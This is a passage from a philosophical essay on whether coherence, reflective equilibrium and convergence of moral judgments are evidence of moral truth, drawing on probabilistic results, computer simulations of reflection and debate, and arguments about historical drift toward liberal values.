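So agreement can be powerful evidence of reliability, but Olsson proved that BonJour's claim fails in this model too. If one report would not change our confidence at all, we must already have been certain that the witnesses were guessing, so their agreement can't change it either.

The model also assumes that unreliable witnesses make separate guesses. Suppose instead that they both repeat a single rumour, which names one of the ten suspects at random. After both have named Forbes, the probability that he did it is 0.19, the same as after one report, and the probability that the witnesses are reliable is still 0.10. The rumour would make them agree just as surely as the truth would, and so would a shared bias.

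### More coherent does not always mean more probable

In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) proved that no measure of coherence based on the probabilities of the claims can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is the more probable one. This holds even if the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility.

They define a witness's reliability, r, as 1 minus the chance of a report when the claim is false divided by the chance of a report when it is true. Smith's accusers have a reliability of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. If two independent witnesses each report a different claim, the probability that both claims are true is

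a₀ / (a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)²)

where a₀, a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities, before any reports, that none, one or both of the claims are false. Bovens and Hartmann compare two pairs of claims:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both true, before any reports | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Exactly one true | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Neither true | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Both true, after reports with reliability 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
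| Both true, after reports with reliability 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Pair B is more probable if the witnesses are very reliable, and Pair A is more probable if they are less reliable. A measure of coherence based only on the claims has to rank the pairs the same way in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Pair A started out more probable, so the comparison may seem unfair. Requiring equal starting probabilities does solve the problem for pairs, but Bovens and Hartmann found two sets of three claims that both start at 0.05 and still switch order depending on reliability. With a reliability of 0.9, their probabilities rise to 0.61 and 0.65, and with a reliability of 0.5, they rise to 0.17 and 0.15.

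Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Agreement on an unlikely story is more striking than agreement on a likely one, but the unlikely story also needs more evidence to become probable. Which story ends up more probable depends on how much we trusted the witnesses at the start.

Despite these results, coherence could still be a rough guide to truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set of propositions was usually the more probable. But choosing between two moral theories by their coherence with people's judgments may require knowing how reliable those judgments are, and the judgments themselves do not show this.

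### One person's judgments and many people's

Ana may give low scores for ignoring a distant famine, a distant epidemic and a distant flood, as well as the distant child. These judgments fit together, but they all come from Ana. If she generally discounts distant suffering, they are more like one witness repeating a story than several witnesses agreeing. She may also have adjusted her later answers to match her earlier ones. Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, makes a similar point about memory, that someone who seems to remember one thing is more likely to seem to remember other things that fit it.

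Agreement between Ana, Ben and Chloe is better evidence, because each of them probably lacks the others' personal biases. If they have never discussed the cases, we can also rule out collusion. But they may still rely on a common moral sensibility, which plays the role of the shared evidence in the jury model.

Suppose we give the claim that distance matters a prior probability of 0.1, for illustration. If our common sensibility would lead everyone to accept the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, then universal acceptance raises its probability to 0.31, whether we ask two people or eight billion. If our sensibility has no connection with the truth, the probability stays at 0.1, and our agreement can't show whether that connection exists.

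### Replies to the impossibility results

Huemer no longer thinks his theorem refutes BonJour's position. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, based on a paper he published in 2011, he explains that the theorem requires too strict a form of independence. It is enough that, once one witness has made a claim, the other is more likely to make the same claim if it is true than if it is false.

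For example, suppose that when a claim is true, two witnesses both assert it half the time and both stay silent the other half. When it is false, each asserts it half the time, independently of the other. One witness's assertion alone is not evidence for the claim, since its probability is one half either way. But both witnesses assert the claim with probability 0.5 if it is true and 0.25 if it is false. If the claim initially has a probability of 0.1, hearing both assert it raises that to 0.18.

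However, joint silence is also twice as likely if the claim is true, so it too raises the probability to 0.18. Huemer proves that this odd result follows whenever two reports support a claim together but neither changes its probability alone. He suggests defining a worthless report instead as one that has no effect when the other witness fails to back it up. This avoids the problem, but a report that is worthless by this definition still raises the claim's probability when we don't yet know what the other witness will say. Each report then has some credibility of its own in the sense that the 1997 theorem required.

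Huemer's weaker condition is that people agree more readily on truths than on falsehoods. This does not help against a shared bias, which may make them agree just as readily on a falsehood. In his 2006 review, Huemer said it was not clear how anyone relying on coherence could justify the condition.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Gregory Wheeler also questions the independence assumptions, and he suggests asking whether coherence is a sign of reliable sources rather than of true claims. He is right that independence matters a lot, since it accounts for the whole difference between 0.64 and 0.31 in the Smith case. But without that assumption, we need to know how the reports are connected before we can conclude anything from their agreement. And as the rumour example shows, agreement is no sign of reliability when unreliable sources would all make the same mistake.

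Other philosophers, including Wouter Meijs and Igor Douven, who have surveyed the ways around the impossibility results, object to what the proofs hold fixed when comparing two sets of claims. Huemer gives an example using a measure by Tomoji Shogenji, which divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If we compare only sets whose individual claims start out equally probable, the set that is more coherent by this measure is also more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that if we hold enough fixed, coherence will track truth by definition.

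These comparisons also assume that the witnesses behind both sets are equally reliable. A bias about distance would violate that assumption by making judgments about distant cases less reliable than judgments about nearby ones.

Poston accepts Huemer's theorem but denies that we must find each report credible before we notice that they agree. One night he saw an odd shadow in his toddler's room and ignored it. Later the toddler said something like "snake", and a few days after that Poston's six-year-old daughter said "Oh, it's a snake". Both children often played make-believe, so neither remark would have worried him by itself. The three events together led him to search the room, where he found a snake.

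Poston compares this to tossing a coin we assume is fair. If we assign zero probability to its being biased, we will never change our minds under the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, even after 723 heads in 1,000 tosses. But a sensible person would give up the assumption. Poston argues that coherence can similarly make us realise that the individual reports were evidence all along.

This is a good account of how people reason, and it could move someone who began by dismissing all moral judgments as worthless. But coherence persuades us in these cases because the other explanations for it are poor. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, illustrates this with the philosopher Paul Thagard's scoring method, which gives an explanation points for its links to the evidence and for excluding its rivals. When one witness makes a claim,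 "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" tie at 2 points each. When two witnesses with no known contact make the same claim, the explanation that both are truthful and independent scores 12. The explanation that they are colluding to mislead us scores 11, because it doesn't explain why nobody saw them in contact.

A bias shared by all humans would explain why people who have never met make the same moral judgment. It would explain this equally well as the hypothesis that they are all correct.

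*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that the impossibility results do not apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. If two people both mention that the thief had a limp, for instance, we have more reason to think they saw the same person. But agreement in detail doesn't rule out a common error, since two copies of a faulty map will match on every street.

### Inconsistency proves that something is wrong

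Suppose someone believes that a red box is heavier than a blue one, that the blue box is heavier than a green one, and that the green box is heavier than the red one. These claims can't all be true, so we can be certain, without weighing the boxes, that this person has made a mistake. But any two of the claims could be true, so we can't tell which one is false.

Moral judgments can conflict in the same way. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe come to accept a principle of equal concern, according to which a child's life matters just as much wherever the child is. Since the sacrifice is the same in both cases, the principle implies that letting either child die is equally wrong. The three of them now hold three beliefs that can't all be true:

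- Letting the nearby child die has a wrongness of 85.
- Letting the distant child die has a wrongness of 40.
- The two acts are equally wrong.

At least one of these three claims is false. To know this, we need only assume that moral truths don't contradict one another, much as Regnault assumed that an object has only one temperature at a time. The conflict also limits how confident anyone should be in them. The probabilities of three claims that can't all be true add up to at most 2, so a person who is 90 percent sure of each is too confident in at least one.

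Each of these revisions removes the conflict:

| Revision | Nearby child | Distant child | Equal concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the distant case more harshly | 85 | 85 | Keep |
| Judge the nearby case more leniently | 40 | 40 | Keep |
| Let distance count | 85 | 40 | Reject |

Many people who accept equal concern would raise the score for the distant child, because they are very sure that letting the nearby child die is terrible. But that confidence is another human judgment, and the inconsistency alone gives no reason to favour it. (The section "Reflection on one's own judgments" discusses how people make such adjustments.)

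If we try to keep as many judgments as possible, we may count one mistake many times. Suppose Ana has also given low scores in a dozen other distant cases. We would then reject the principle, giving up one belief rather than changing thirteen scores, even if a single bias produced all thirteen.

Some shared biases produce no conflict among judgments. Suppose the correct score is 85 for both children and everyone is 15 points too lenient. People would score both cases at 70, which is consistent with equal concern. A bias about distance can also go unnoticed if it affects principles as well as judgments about cases. Ana would then find it obvious that duties weaken with distance, and her scores of 90 and 45 would fit that principle.

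More coherent judgments can contain more errors. Suppose equal concern for a nearby child and a distant one is correct, and letting either die has a wrongness of 85. People who accept this principle but score letting the distant child die at 40 have made one mistake, which they might notice because the score conflicts with the principle. People who give the same scores and reject the principle have made two mistakes, but their beliefs are consistent.

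## Reflection on one's own judgments

A person whose judgments conflict has to decide which ones to give up. The standard method in ethics is *reflective equilibrium*, in which people adjust their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. Nelson Goodman proposed a similar method for logic in the 1950s. John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used it to defend his account of a just society.

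### How the method works

Cath (2016), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes three stages:

1. People collect their initial judgments about a subject. Rawls let in only *considered judgments*, which people make in conditions where they are unlikely to go wrong.
2. They look for principles that account for these judgments. T. M. Scanlon's test is whether someone who simply applied the principles, without asking what seemed right, would have reached the same judgments.
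3. They resolve conflicts by changing judgments, principles or both, and go back and forth until everything coheres.

Defenders of the method usually treat the end point as an ideal that people may never reach.

Ana's scores for the two children conflict with the principle of equal concern and fit the principle that duties weaken with distance. If she considers nothing else, she will probably accept the second principle.

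That would be a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, which covers only her judgments and the principles that systematise them. To reach a *wide* one, she must also consider rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and background theories, such as those about human psychology and how societies work. Knight explains in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that a principle can be preferred because it fits the most plausible background theories, even if it fits the initial judgments less well. Ana might find that her best theory of what a person is gives no importance to location, and raise her score for the distant child.

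A person can mistakenly count the same judgments twice, first as support for a principle and then as support for the background theory that favours it. To prevent this, Norman Daniels requires background theories to rest on a separate set of judgments, but both sets can still contain the same error.

### What the filters remove

Rawls and later defenders of the method have proposed several ways to keep bad judgments out or expose them later:

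| Filter | What it removes |
|---|---|
| The person is calm, rested and sober | Errors from haste, fear, anger or drink |
| The person has nothing to gain or lose | Self-interest |
| The facts and the logic are right | Ignorance and bad inferences |
| The person is confident, and stays so over time | Guesses and passing moods |
| The judgment fits the best background theories | Views that depend on discredited ideas |
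| The person has studied other people's views and had unfamiliar experiences | The effects of a particular upbringing |

These filters reduce noise and personal bias, and they can also remove some shared bias. Suppose distance lowers everyone's score for the distant child from 85 to 40, and 10 of those 45 points come from a false belief that distant children suffer less. Once people learn the facts, the average score rises to 50. The other 35 points of bias remain, and 50 now looks like humanity's considered view.

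The filters miss those 35 points because each filter relies on a difference between better and worse conditions for judging. For example, a sober person can notice a mistake that someone else makes because they are drunk. If people make the same mistake even when they are calm, disinterested and well informed, the filters don't expose it.

Knight rejects the confidence filter. He imagines someone who weakly accepts all ten of one principle's verdicts on ten cases, but is certain of one of a rival principle's verdicts and has no confidence in the other nine. The filter would discard the ten weak judgments, so this person would choose the rival because of a single case. The filter may also do more harm than good against a shared bias, since people tend to feel sure of a judgment that nobody they meet has ever questioned.

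Knight puts more trust in the last filter. He follows Michael DePaul's "radical" version of the method, in which people seek out experiences that might offset the biases in their upbringing. For example, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women. This is good advice for a bias that some people lack, but if all humans share a bias, the film's director and its subjects have it too.

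Knight accepts that a prejudice may run so deep that people keep it after the fullest reflection, and says that little can be done about it. He does not count this against reflective equilibrium, because he thinks every other method of justification in ethics has the same limit.

### Kelly and McGrath's objection

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) begins by defending the method of reflective equilibrium against a common complaint, that people who start from bad judgments may end up with false beliefs. Scientists would also reach false conclusions if the evidence in their world consistently misled them, and nobody thinks this discredits the scientific method. So the mere possibility of a shared bias is not a good reason to reject reflective equilibrium.

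Kelly and McGrath's own objection is that someone could use the method perfectly and end up with *unreasonable* beliefs. They imagine a person, whom Cath calls Bill, who judges that morality requires people to kill at random from time to time. Bill is calm and confident, knows all the relevant facts, and has nothing to gain. His judgment passes Rawls's filters, and he may still hold it when he reaches equilibrium. They think he obviously should not believe it.

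They suggest that people should start only from judgments they are justified in holding. But then the most interesting question is what makes some starting points better than others, and the search for equilibrium doesn't answer it.

Cath replies that Bill's other beliefs matter. If his other moral beliefs are like ours, the one about killing will clash with them and he will probably drop it. If he has many other strange beliefs, or is far more certain of this one than of anything else, he may keep it. But then he is so unlike us that Cath no longer finds it obvious that he is being unreasonable. Cath also argues that the proposed repair fails because people can be justified in believing something false, so Bill might be justified in his starting judgment. Requiring people to start from *knowledge* would exclude him, but that amounts to complaining that the method can lead to falsehood, which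 Kelly and McGrath had said was no objection.

Readers can see that Bill has gone wrong because they don't share his belief. Kelly and McGrath recommend testing the method on people whose starting judgments seem perverse to us, because we are too easily impressed by it when we start from our own. If all humans shared a bias, everyone would be in Bill's position, with no one free of the bias to notice the mistake.

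Cath may have successfully defended the claim that people in reflective equilibrium are reasonable. But he reports that defenders of the method typically concede that it may not lead to the truth and say only that it produces justified beliefs. On that view, people who shared a bias and reflected perfectly could all hold beliefs that are justified but false.

### No alternative, and some initial credibility

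Scanlon defends reflective equilibrium as "the only defensible method" for making up our minds about morality, and argues that the apparent alternatives are illusory. Knight agrees that nobody can supply what critics are asking for, a way to choose between moral views without relying on human judgment.

They may be right that there is no other method, and if so, people who want to think about ethics should use this one. But the lack of an alternative is not evidence that the method's results are accurate.

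Richard Brandt asked why coherence should count for anything if the initial judgments have no credibility of their own. He said that one coherent set of fictions is no better than another. The probabilistic results on coherence support him, since agreement among reports that have no individual credibility does not make what they report more likely to be true.

Many defenders therefore accept that initial judgments need some credibility, and have suggested sources for it. Knight argues that we cannot rule out theories of ethics on which people's beliefs, or at least their reflective beliefs, tend to be true. Since nobody has shown that a moral claim is less likely to be true when people believe it, people's belief in it is weak evidence for it. William Lycan holds that a belief gains a tiny amount of justification just from seeming true, and that it can support other beliefs only as part of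 a larger system.

These proposals answer Brandt's objection, but under them a biased judgment has as much justification as an accurate one. Ana's belief that distance matters would be slightly justified whether it was biased or accurate.

### Extra-wide reflective equilibrium

Experiments have found that people's answers to philosophical thought experiments depend on the wording and the order of the questions. In *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium*, Director takes this evidence of bias seriously but thinks philosophers cannot do without intuitions. Director proposes that they look for equilibrium in groups designed to expose one another's biases.

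The groups should be as large as practical and include people from marginalised communities and people with many different viewpoints and methods. Speakers wait in a queue, have a time limit, and may not interrupt. The members don't have to reach agreement, because the aim is for each to learn which of their own intuitions are biased.

Director gives the example of Rawls, who imagined the people choosing principles of justice as heads of households. Susan Moller Okin pointed out that this left out questions of justice within the family. If the two had reflected together, Rawls could have answered her or changed his theory.

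This example shows why a diverse group is useful. Okin noticed something that Rawls had missed, probably because her experience was different from his. If all humans shared a bias, no member of the group would be in a position to notice it.

Director also offers two kinds of evidence that groups reduce bias. One is psychological research on contact between social groups, including a study of more than a thousand students at a multicultural high school, which found less bias between groups when they met on fair terms. This research measures how people regard members of other groups, so it is evidence about prejudice, not about whether a moral judgment that both groups share is correct.

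Condorcet's jury theorem favours large groups only if each member is more likely to be right than wrong. Director assumes that a philosopher has at least a 51 percent chance of answering a question in their own research area correctly. A shared bias could easily push that chance below one half on the questions it affects, so the argument assumes from the start that any such bias is absent or weak.

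Director claims only that the method would reduce bias without eliminating it. That is plausible for the biases that differ between people.

### Computer models of reflection

Philosophers have argued about reflective equilibrium for decades without saying exactly what it involves. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned it into a procedure a computer can follow.

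Their model represents a topic as a list of sentences and their negations, together with valid arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences the person accepts, and a *theory* is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. The computer scores each combination of commitments and theory on three things:

- *Account* measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies.
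- *Systematicity* is higher when a theory has few principles and many implications.
- *Faithfulness* is higher when the person has given up few of their initial commitments.

The total is a weighted average of the three scores. Starting from the initial commitments, the computer picks the theory with the highest total, then the commitments with the highest total given that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

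Beisbart and colleagues tried this on a topic with seven sentences and their negations. From 500 random starting points, the process reached the best possible total 95 percent of the time. In 75 percent of those cases, the theory also implied all the commitments and nothing else, which they call a *full* equilibrium. When they instead varied the weights at random 500 times, the figures were 88 and 65 percent.

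The two children give a small example. Take four sentences:

- It is gravely wrong to let the nearby child die.
- It is gravely wrong to let the distant child die.
- Letting a child die is gravely wrong only if the child is near (the *near* principle).
- Letting a child die is gravely wrong at any distance (the *any-distance* principle).

Suppose each principle implies a verdict on both children and the rejection of the other principle, with the near principle condemning only the first act. People start by accepting the first sentence and rejecting the second. Once they have adjusted their commitments to match one of the principles, the formulas of Beisbart and colleagues give these scores:

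| | Near principle | Any-distance principle |
|---|---|---|
| Account (weight 0.55) | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity (weight 0.35) | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness (weight 0.10) | 1 | 0.94 |
| Total | 1 | 0.994 |

The principles are equally simple and end up fitting people's commitments equally well. The near principle wins because it lets people keep both of their initial judgments, and the truth about the distant child does not affect the result. If they had started by condemning both acts, the any-distance principle would have won by the same margin.

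Removing the reward for faithfulness would not help. The totals would then be tied, but the process would still arrive at the near principle because it starts by looking for a theory that fits the initial judgments.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the same model to measure how much the end point depends on the starting point. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points. About half of the 26,000 runs could reach a full equilibrium, and 77 percent of those led to only one. When both starting points for a set led to exactly one full equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same in only 27 percent of cases.

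Reflection still brought people closer together. Only 7 percent of the pairs had compatible starting points, but 31 percent had compatible end points.

Freivogel then took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. Typically, about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, with only about 22 different equilibria among them. So the method does not justify every combination of beliefs. But in all 30 sets, every sentence belonged to some equilibrium and its negation belonged to another, so whether a given sentence survived depended on the starting point.

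Neither Beisbart and colleagues nor Freivogel specifies which moral sentences are correct, so their models cannot represent an error common to all starting points. To test such an error, someone could choose a set of correct answers, put the same mistake into every starting point, and count how often reflection removes it. This would show which kinds of mistake reflection can remove. People reflecting on real moral questions could not make the same count, because they do not know the correct answers.

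Later models are mostly about whether people end up agreeing. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) found it surprisingly difficult to get a community to settle on a few equilibria, even when every member was sure to reach one. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes a newer model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter in which communication makes agreement more likely (discussed in "Convergence under argument"). It also describes a Bayesian model by Finnur Dellsén, in which a person in equilibrium accepts what follows from the comprehensive theory that their own degrees of belief support best. If those degrees of belief contain a shared bias, that theory may contain it too.

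### Can reflection correct itself?

The best defence of reflective equilibrium is that people can revise any judgment, any principle, and even their standards for deciding what to revise. In the version that Daniels and Scanlon favour, a theory has to fit the judgments people hold at the end of the process, so a clash with an initial judgment may not count against it. A shared bias would then be open to revision too, and enough reflection might eventually remove it.

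This is a good answer to critics who say the method only tidies up prejudices. In Freivogel's example about runaway trolleys, the model leads a person to give up a popular judgment. The person starts out believing that a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. The person also believes that a judge may not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages, and that nobody may push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that threatens five people. A single principle, that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone, explains the last two beliefs. Under the model, the person adopts this principle and rejects the belief about the bystander.

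But people who are free to revise any judgment may still not revise the mistaken ones. Beisbart and colleagues prove that no step in their process lowers the total score, and they call this progress. The score measures fit, simplicity and closeness to the starting point, so it can rise while people move further from the truth.

People revise a judgment because of something else they believe, and whether the revision is an improvement depends on whether that belief is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives an example of how hard it is to tell whether the belief is correct. Many people initially think that rationing medical treatment by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they consider that everyone ages but people do not change race.

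Suppose a treatment is available only to people under 70, and two people each live to 80. Both are eligible for 70 years and ineligible for 10. If the treatment were available only to members of one race, one of them might be eligible for all 80 years and the other for none. So an age limit that applies to everyone throughout life need not create inequality between people. Many people who notice this come to think that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable.

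Suppose all humans began by condemning age limits and this argument changed everyone's mind, so that reflection seemed to have corrected a universal error. The argument would still depend on the moral judgment that fairness is about how people's whole lives compare, because the fact that everyone ages doesn't by itself imply anything about fairness. Someone who thinks fairness applies at each moment can accept all the facts and still object that a 75-year-old is being denied what a 30-year-old receives.

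Is the judgment about whole lives free of bias? Here are two possibilities:

| | Initial judgment against age limits | Judgment about whole lives | Effect of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are too quick to treat age like race | Mistaken | Correct | Removes a shared error |
| People care too little about the old | Correct | Mistaken, and attractive because of the bias | Adds a shared error |

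In both cases, people start with the same judgment, hear the same argument and reach the same conclusion. They could then examine the judgment about whole lives, but only by relying on further judgments, which a bias against the old could also affect.

New facts sometimes play a larger part. Brun and colleagues report an example from Manuel Cordes about the rule against double jeopardy, which barred British courts from reopening a case they had already decided. When DNA testing made it possible to prove that an acquitted person was guilty, the rule came to clash with people's moral judgments about such cases. Moral bias doesn't affect what a DNA test shows, but people had to judge for themselves that letting a guilty person go free was worse than trying someone twice, because the test could not establish that.

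## Convergence under argument

A person reflecting alone has only their own judgments to work with, but in an argument other people can point out what that person has missed. When people who began with opposing moral views come to agree, many philosophers take the agreement as a sign that the view they now share is true.

### Three kinds of agreement

Before they discussed it with anyone, Ana, Ben and Chloe all thought that letting the distant child die was much less wrong. This is *existing agreement*. Suppose Dan, who gives both cases a score of 85, then argues with them until all four give the same scores. This is *agreement reached by argument*. Philosophers also discuss *ideal agreement*, which is what people would agree on if they knew all the relevant facts, made no mistakes in reasoning and had enough time. Nobody has observed ideal agreement, so claims about it are predictions.

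Existing agreement may not last. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) points out that people with very different values all want health and wealth, partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, they may disagree about how to use them. People also have an incentive to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

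The philosopher Derek Parfit had higher hopes for agreement that people reach by thinking. *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) quotes a passage from his *On What Matters* (2011), which says that evolution distorted humanity's earliest moral beliefs, but that "those distortions are being overcome" and true moral beliefs are spreading. Parfit also hoped that nearly everyone would reach similar moral beliefs if they knew the facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

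If a bias shared by all humans counts as a distorting influence, Parfit's claim is about people who lack that bias, and agreement among actual humans can't test the claim. If the bias doesn't count, people could meet all of Parfit's conditions and still agree on an error.

Michael Smith argued in 1994 that because moral argument has settled disputes that once looked hopeless, it will probably settle many of today's. He thought the best explanation of this success is that people are discovering moral truths. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, replies that Smith first has to show that people changed their minds because of good arguments.

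### What convergence can prove

*When is Consensus Knowledge Based?* asks when we may infer that a claim is true from a consensus on it, if we cannot check the claim independently. Probability theory gives part of the answer. Convergence is evidence that people have found the truth only to the extent that they would have been less likely to converge if they had not found it.

Suppose we start with even odds between two hypotheses. Either moral judgment tracks the truth, or it merely reflects a psychology that people share. If people have a 0.9 chance of converging when judgment tracks the truth and a 0.8 chance when they merely share a psychology, then seeing them converge raises our confidence that judgment tracks the truth to

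(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

The result changes a great deal with the chance that people would converge anyway:

| Chance of converging if judgment tracks truth | Chance of converging if it doesn't | Confidence after people converge | Confidence if they never converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

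In the second row, we would learn more from lasting disagreement than from agreement, because people who share a psychology would probably agree whether or not they were right.

Bernard Williams held a similar view. He thought that humans might well come to share an ethical outlook, but that its correctness would not explain their agreement, whereas correctness might explain agreement among scientists.

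Hassan describes several ways people can come to agree without good reasons. Skilled speakers can persuade people with bad arguments. Listeners concede more to attractive people, and in one study young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer when it came from an attractive woman. When one group occupies another's land, the occupied people may lose what they need to maintain their own moral views.

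He also cites a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, in which people in a dark room watched a spot of light that seemed to move. At first they saw very different movements, but their judgments converged when they described what they saw to a group. The light was standing still. Everyone had the same illusion, and talking to one another made their judgments more alike but did not correct it.

Consensus can even be a sign of error. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* describes a model of group discussion in which the members' interests conflict. If they were all fully informed, they would prefer different options, so they can reach a consensus only if some of them are misinformed.

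### Reasoners with different origins

Agreement is better evidence when the people who agree have biases with separate origins. Suppose societies that had never been in contact each argued their way to the same moral view. If their biases came from local custom, the chance that they would converge on a false view might be 0.1, and their agreement would raise our confidence in the view to 0.90. If they shared a bias that came from human nature, that chance might be 0.8, and their agreement would raise our confidence only to 0.53.

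Agreement between humans and aliens would be a better test than agreement among humans, because a bias peculiar to humans could not explain why aliens shared our views. Forethought suggests asking whether beings with very different starting points, such as humans, aliens and AIs, would converge on the same ethical views under the right conditions.

However, evolution might have given the aliens a similar bias. Animals that raise their own young tend to leave more descendants if they care most about those close to them, and this would also be true on other planets. So if humans and aliens both concluded that a child's distance matters, their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right than if both had concluded that it doesn't, because natural selection could easily lead two species to the first conclusion whether or not it is true.

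An AI system counts as a reasoner of separate origin only if it did not get its moral views from us. A system that learned from human writing would probably pick up any bias that all human writers share. Its agreement with us would then not be independent evidence that our moral views are true.

### The drift toward liberal values

Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that societies have converged on liberalism over history, and that this convergence supports moral truth. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Most societies in history rejected this outlook. But Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and now about half are. Every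 country has outlawed slavery.

Huemer says that people's beliefs changed along with their practices, and that the usual sceptical explanations of moral belief can't explain the change. Biological evolution is too slow to explain, for example, how attitudes to race have changed in the United States, which had segregation laws until the 1960s. Culture can change quickly, but saying that it changed doesn't explain why so many cultures moved in the same direction on so many issues.

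Huemer compares this with the history of science. Early societies had very different beliefs about where the Earth came from, and their descendants came to accept the same account once they saw the evidence. If there are moral truths and people have even a weak ability to recognise them, we should expect the same pattern in ethics. He adds that liberal values do not look like the product of bias, since we would expect both evolution and culture to make people favour their own group.

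This argument is weaker the more likely the drift would have been if liberal values were not true. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, thinks it would have been quite likely. The changes were not independent of one another. Slavery was often a racist practice, so its opponents and the opponents of racism influenced each other. Societies also negotiated with, pressured and copied one another. Many went through the same wars and the same shift to an industrial economy, and similar problems often lead people to adopt similar rules.

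Huemer's list has nine issues: war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, segregation, torture, execution and colonisation. Suppose each change had a probability of 0.9 if judgment tracks the truth and 0.8 if it doesn't. Nine independent changes would raise our confidence that judgment tracks the truth from 0.50 to 0.74, but if a single cause produced all nine, they would raise it only to 0.53. The real figure presumably lies in between, and Hopster's evidence moves it towards the lower end.

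Cofnas proposes two causes of convergence on liberal values, neither of which involves moral truth. First, most people in a brutal hierarchy don't want to be abused, so they push for better treatment whenever they have enough power to get it. Second, as societies become richer and safer, people find it easier to empathise with one another. The first cause also answers Huemer's point about bias, because equality may go against the interests of rulers but it suits nearly everyone else. Cofnas concludes that the convergence does not, by itself, support either side.

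*Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that growing wealth explains these changes better than the slow discovery of moral truth. It also questions whether opinions have converged at all, since it is not obvious that they vary less now than thousands of years ago.

Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a further doubt about calling the drift progress. Our own values come from modern culture, so naturally we see history as having headed in the right direction. They suggest that if Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. People with those values might then have written histories of moral progress too.

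I think Huemer is right that the drift toward liberal values needs an explanation, and random changes would not provide one. But his critics have found causes that would push people toward liberal values whether or not those values were correct, so the drift is only weak evidence that they are.

### Truth without convergence

If convergence is weak evidence of moral truth, is a lack of convergence evidence against it? In *Moral Realism without Convergence* (2010), McGrath argues that there is no reason to believe that rational and informed people would agree about moral truths if there were any, though many philosophers have assumed this. She thinks that people who believe in moral truth are committed only to trivial claims about convergence, such as, perhaps, the claim that people who made no moral mistakes would agree.

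McGrath's position allows for moral truth despite disagreement, because even careful thinkers can fail to find a truth that exists. But the less we expect people to converge on the truth, the weaker their convergence is as evidence that they have found it. Suppose people had a 0.5 chance of converging if their judgment tracked the truth, and a 0.8 chance if they merely shared a psychology. Their agreement would then lower our confidence that their judgment tracks the truth from 0.50 to 0.38. Someone who uses McGrath's argument to explain away disagreement therefore can't also treat agreement as strong evidence.

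### Simulated debates

So far, we have assumed that people with different views come to agree by arguing, without examining how this happens. In his book *Debate Dynamics* (2013), the philosopher Gregor Betz used computer simulations to study whether arguing leads people to agree and whether it leads them to the truth.

In Betz's framework, a *position* marks every sentence under discussion as true or false, so three sentences allow eight positions. An argument such as "p, therefore q" rules out every position in which p is true and q is false. When an argument rules out a debater's position, the debater moves to the nearest remaining one, which means changing their mind about as few sentences as possible.

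In the simplest simulations, the computer makes up the arguments at random. Betz measured how much the arguments constrain the debate by its *inferential density*, which is 0 when every position is open and 1 when only one is left. With 20 sentences, about a million positions are open at the start and 16 remain at a density of 0.8.

Agreement depended partly on whether the remaining positions stayed connected or split into separate clusters. Betz looked at pairs of debaters who already agreed on more than 80 percent of the sentences at a density of 0.4. In debates where the positions split, these pairs' average agreement was well above 95 percent by a density of 0.8. Where the positions stayed connected, similar pairs did not reach that level until a density of about 0.9. So debaters who start close together can reach agreement quickly because they are confined to the same cluster, and the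 truth may be in a different one.

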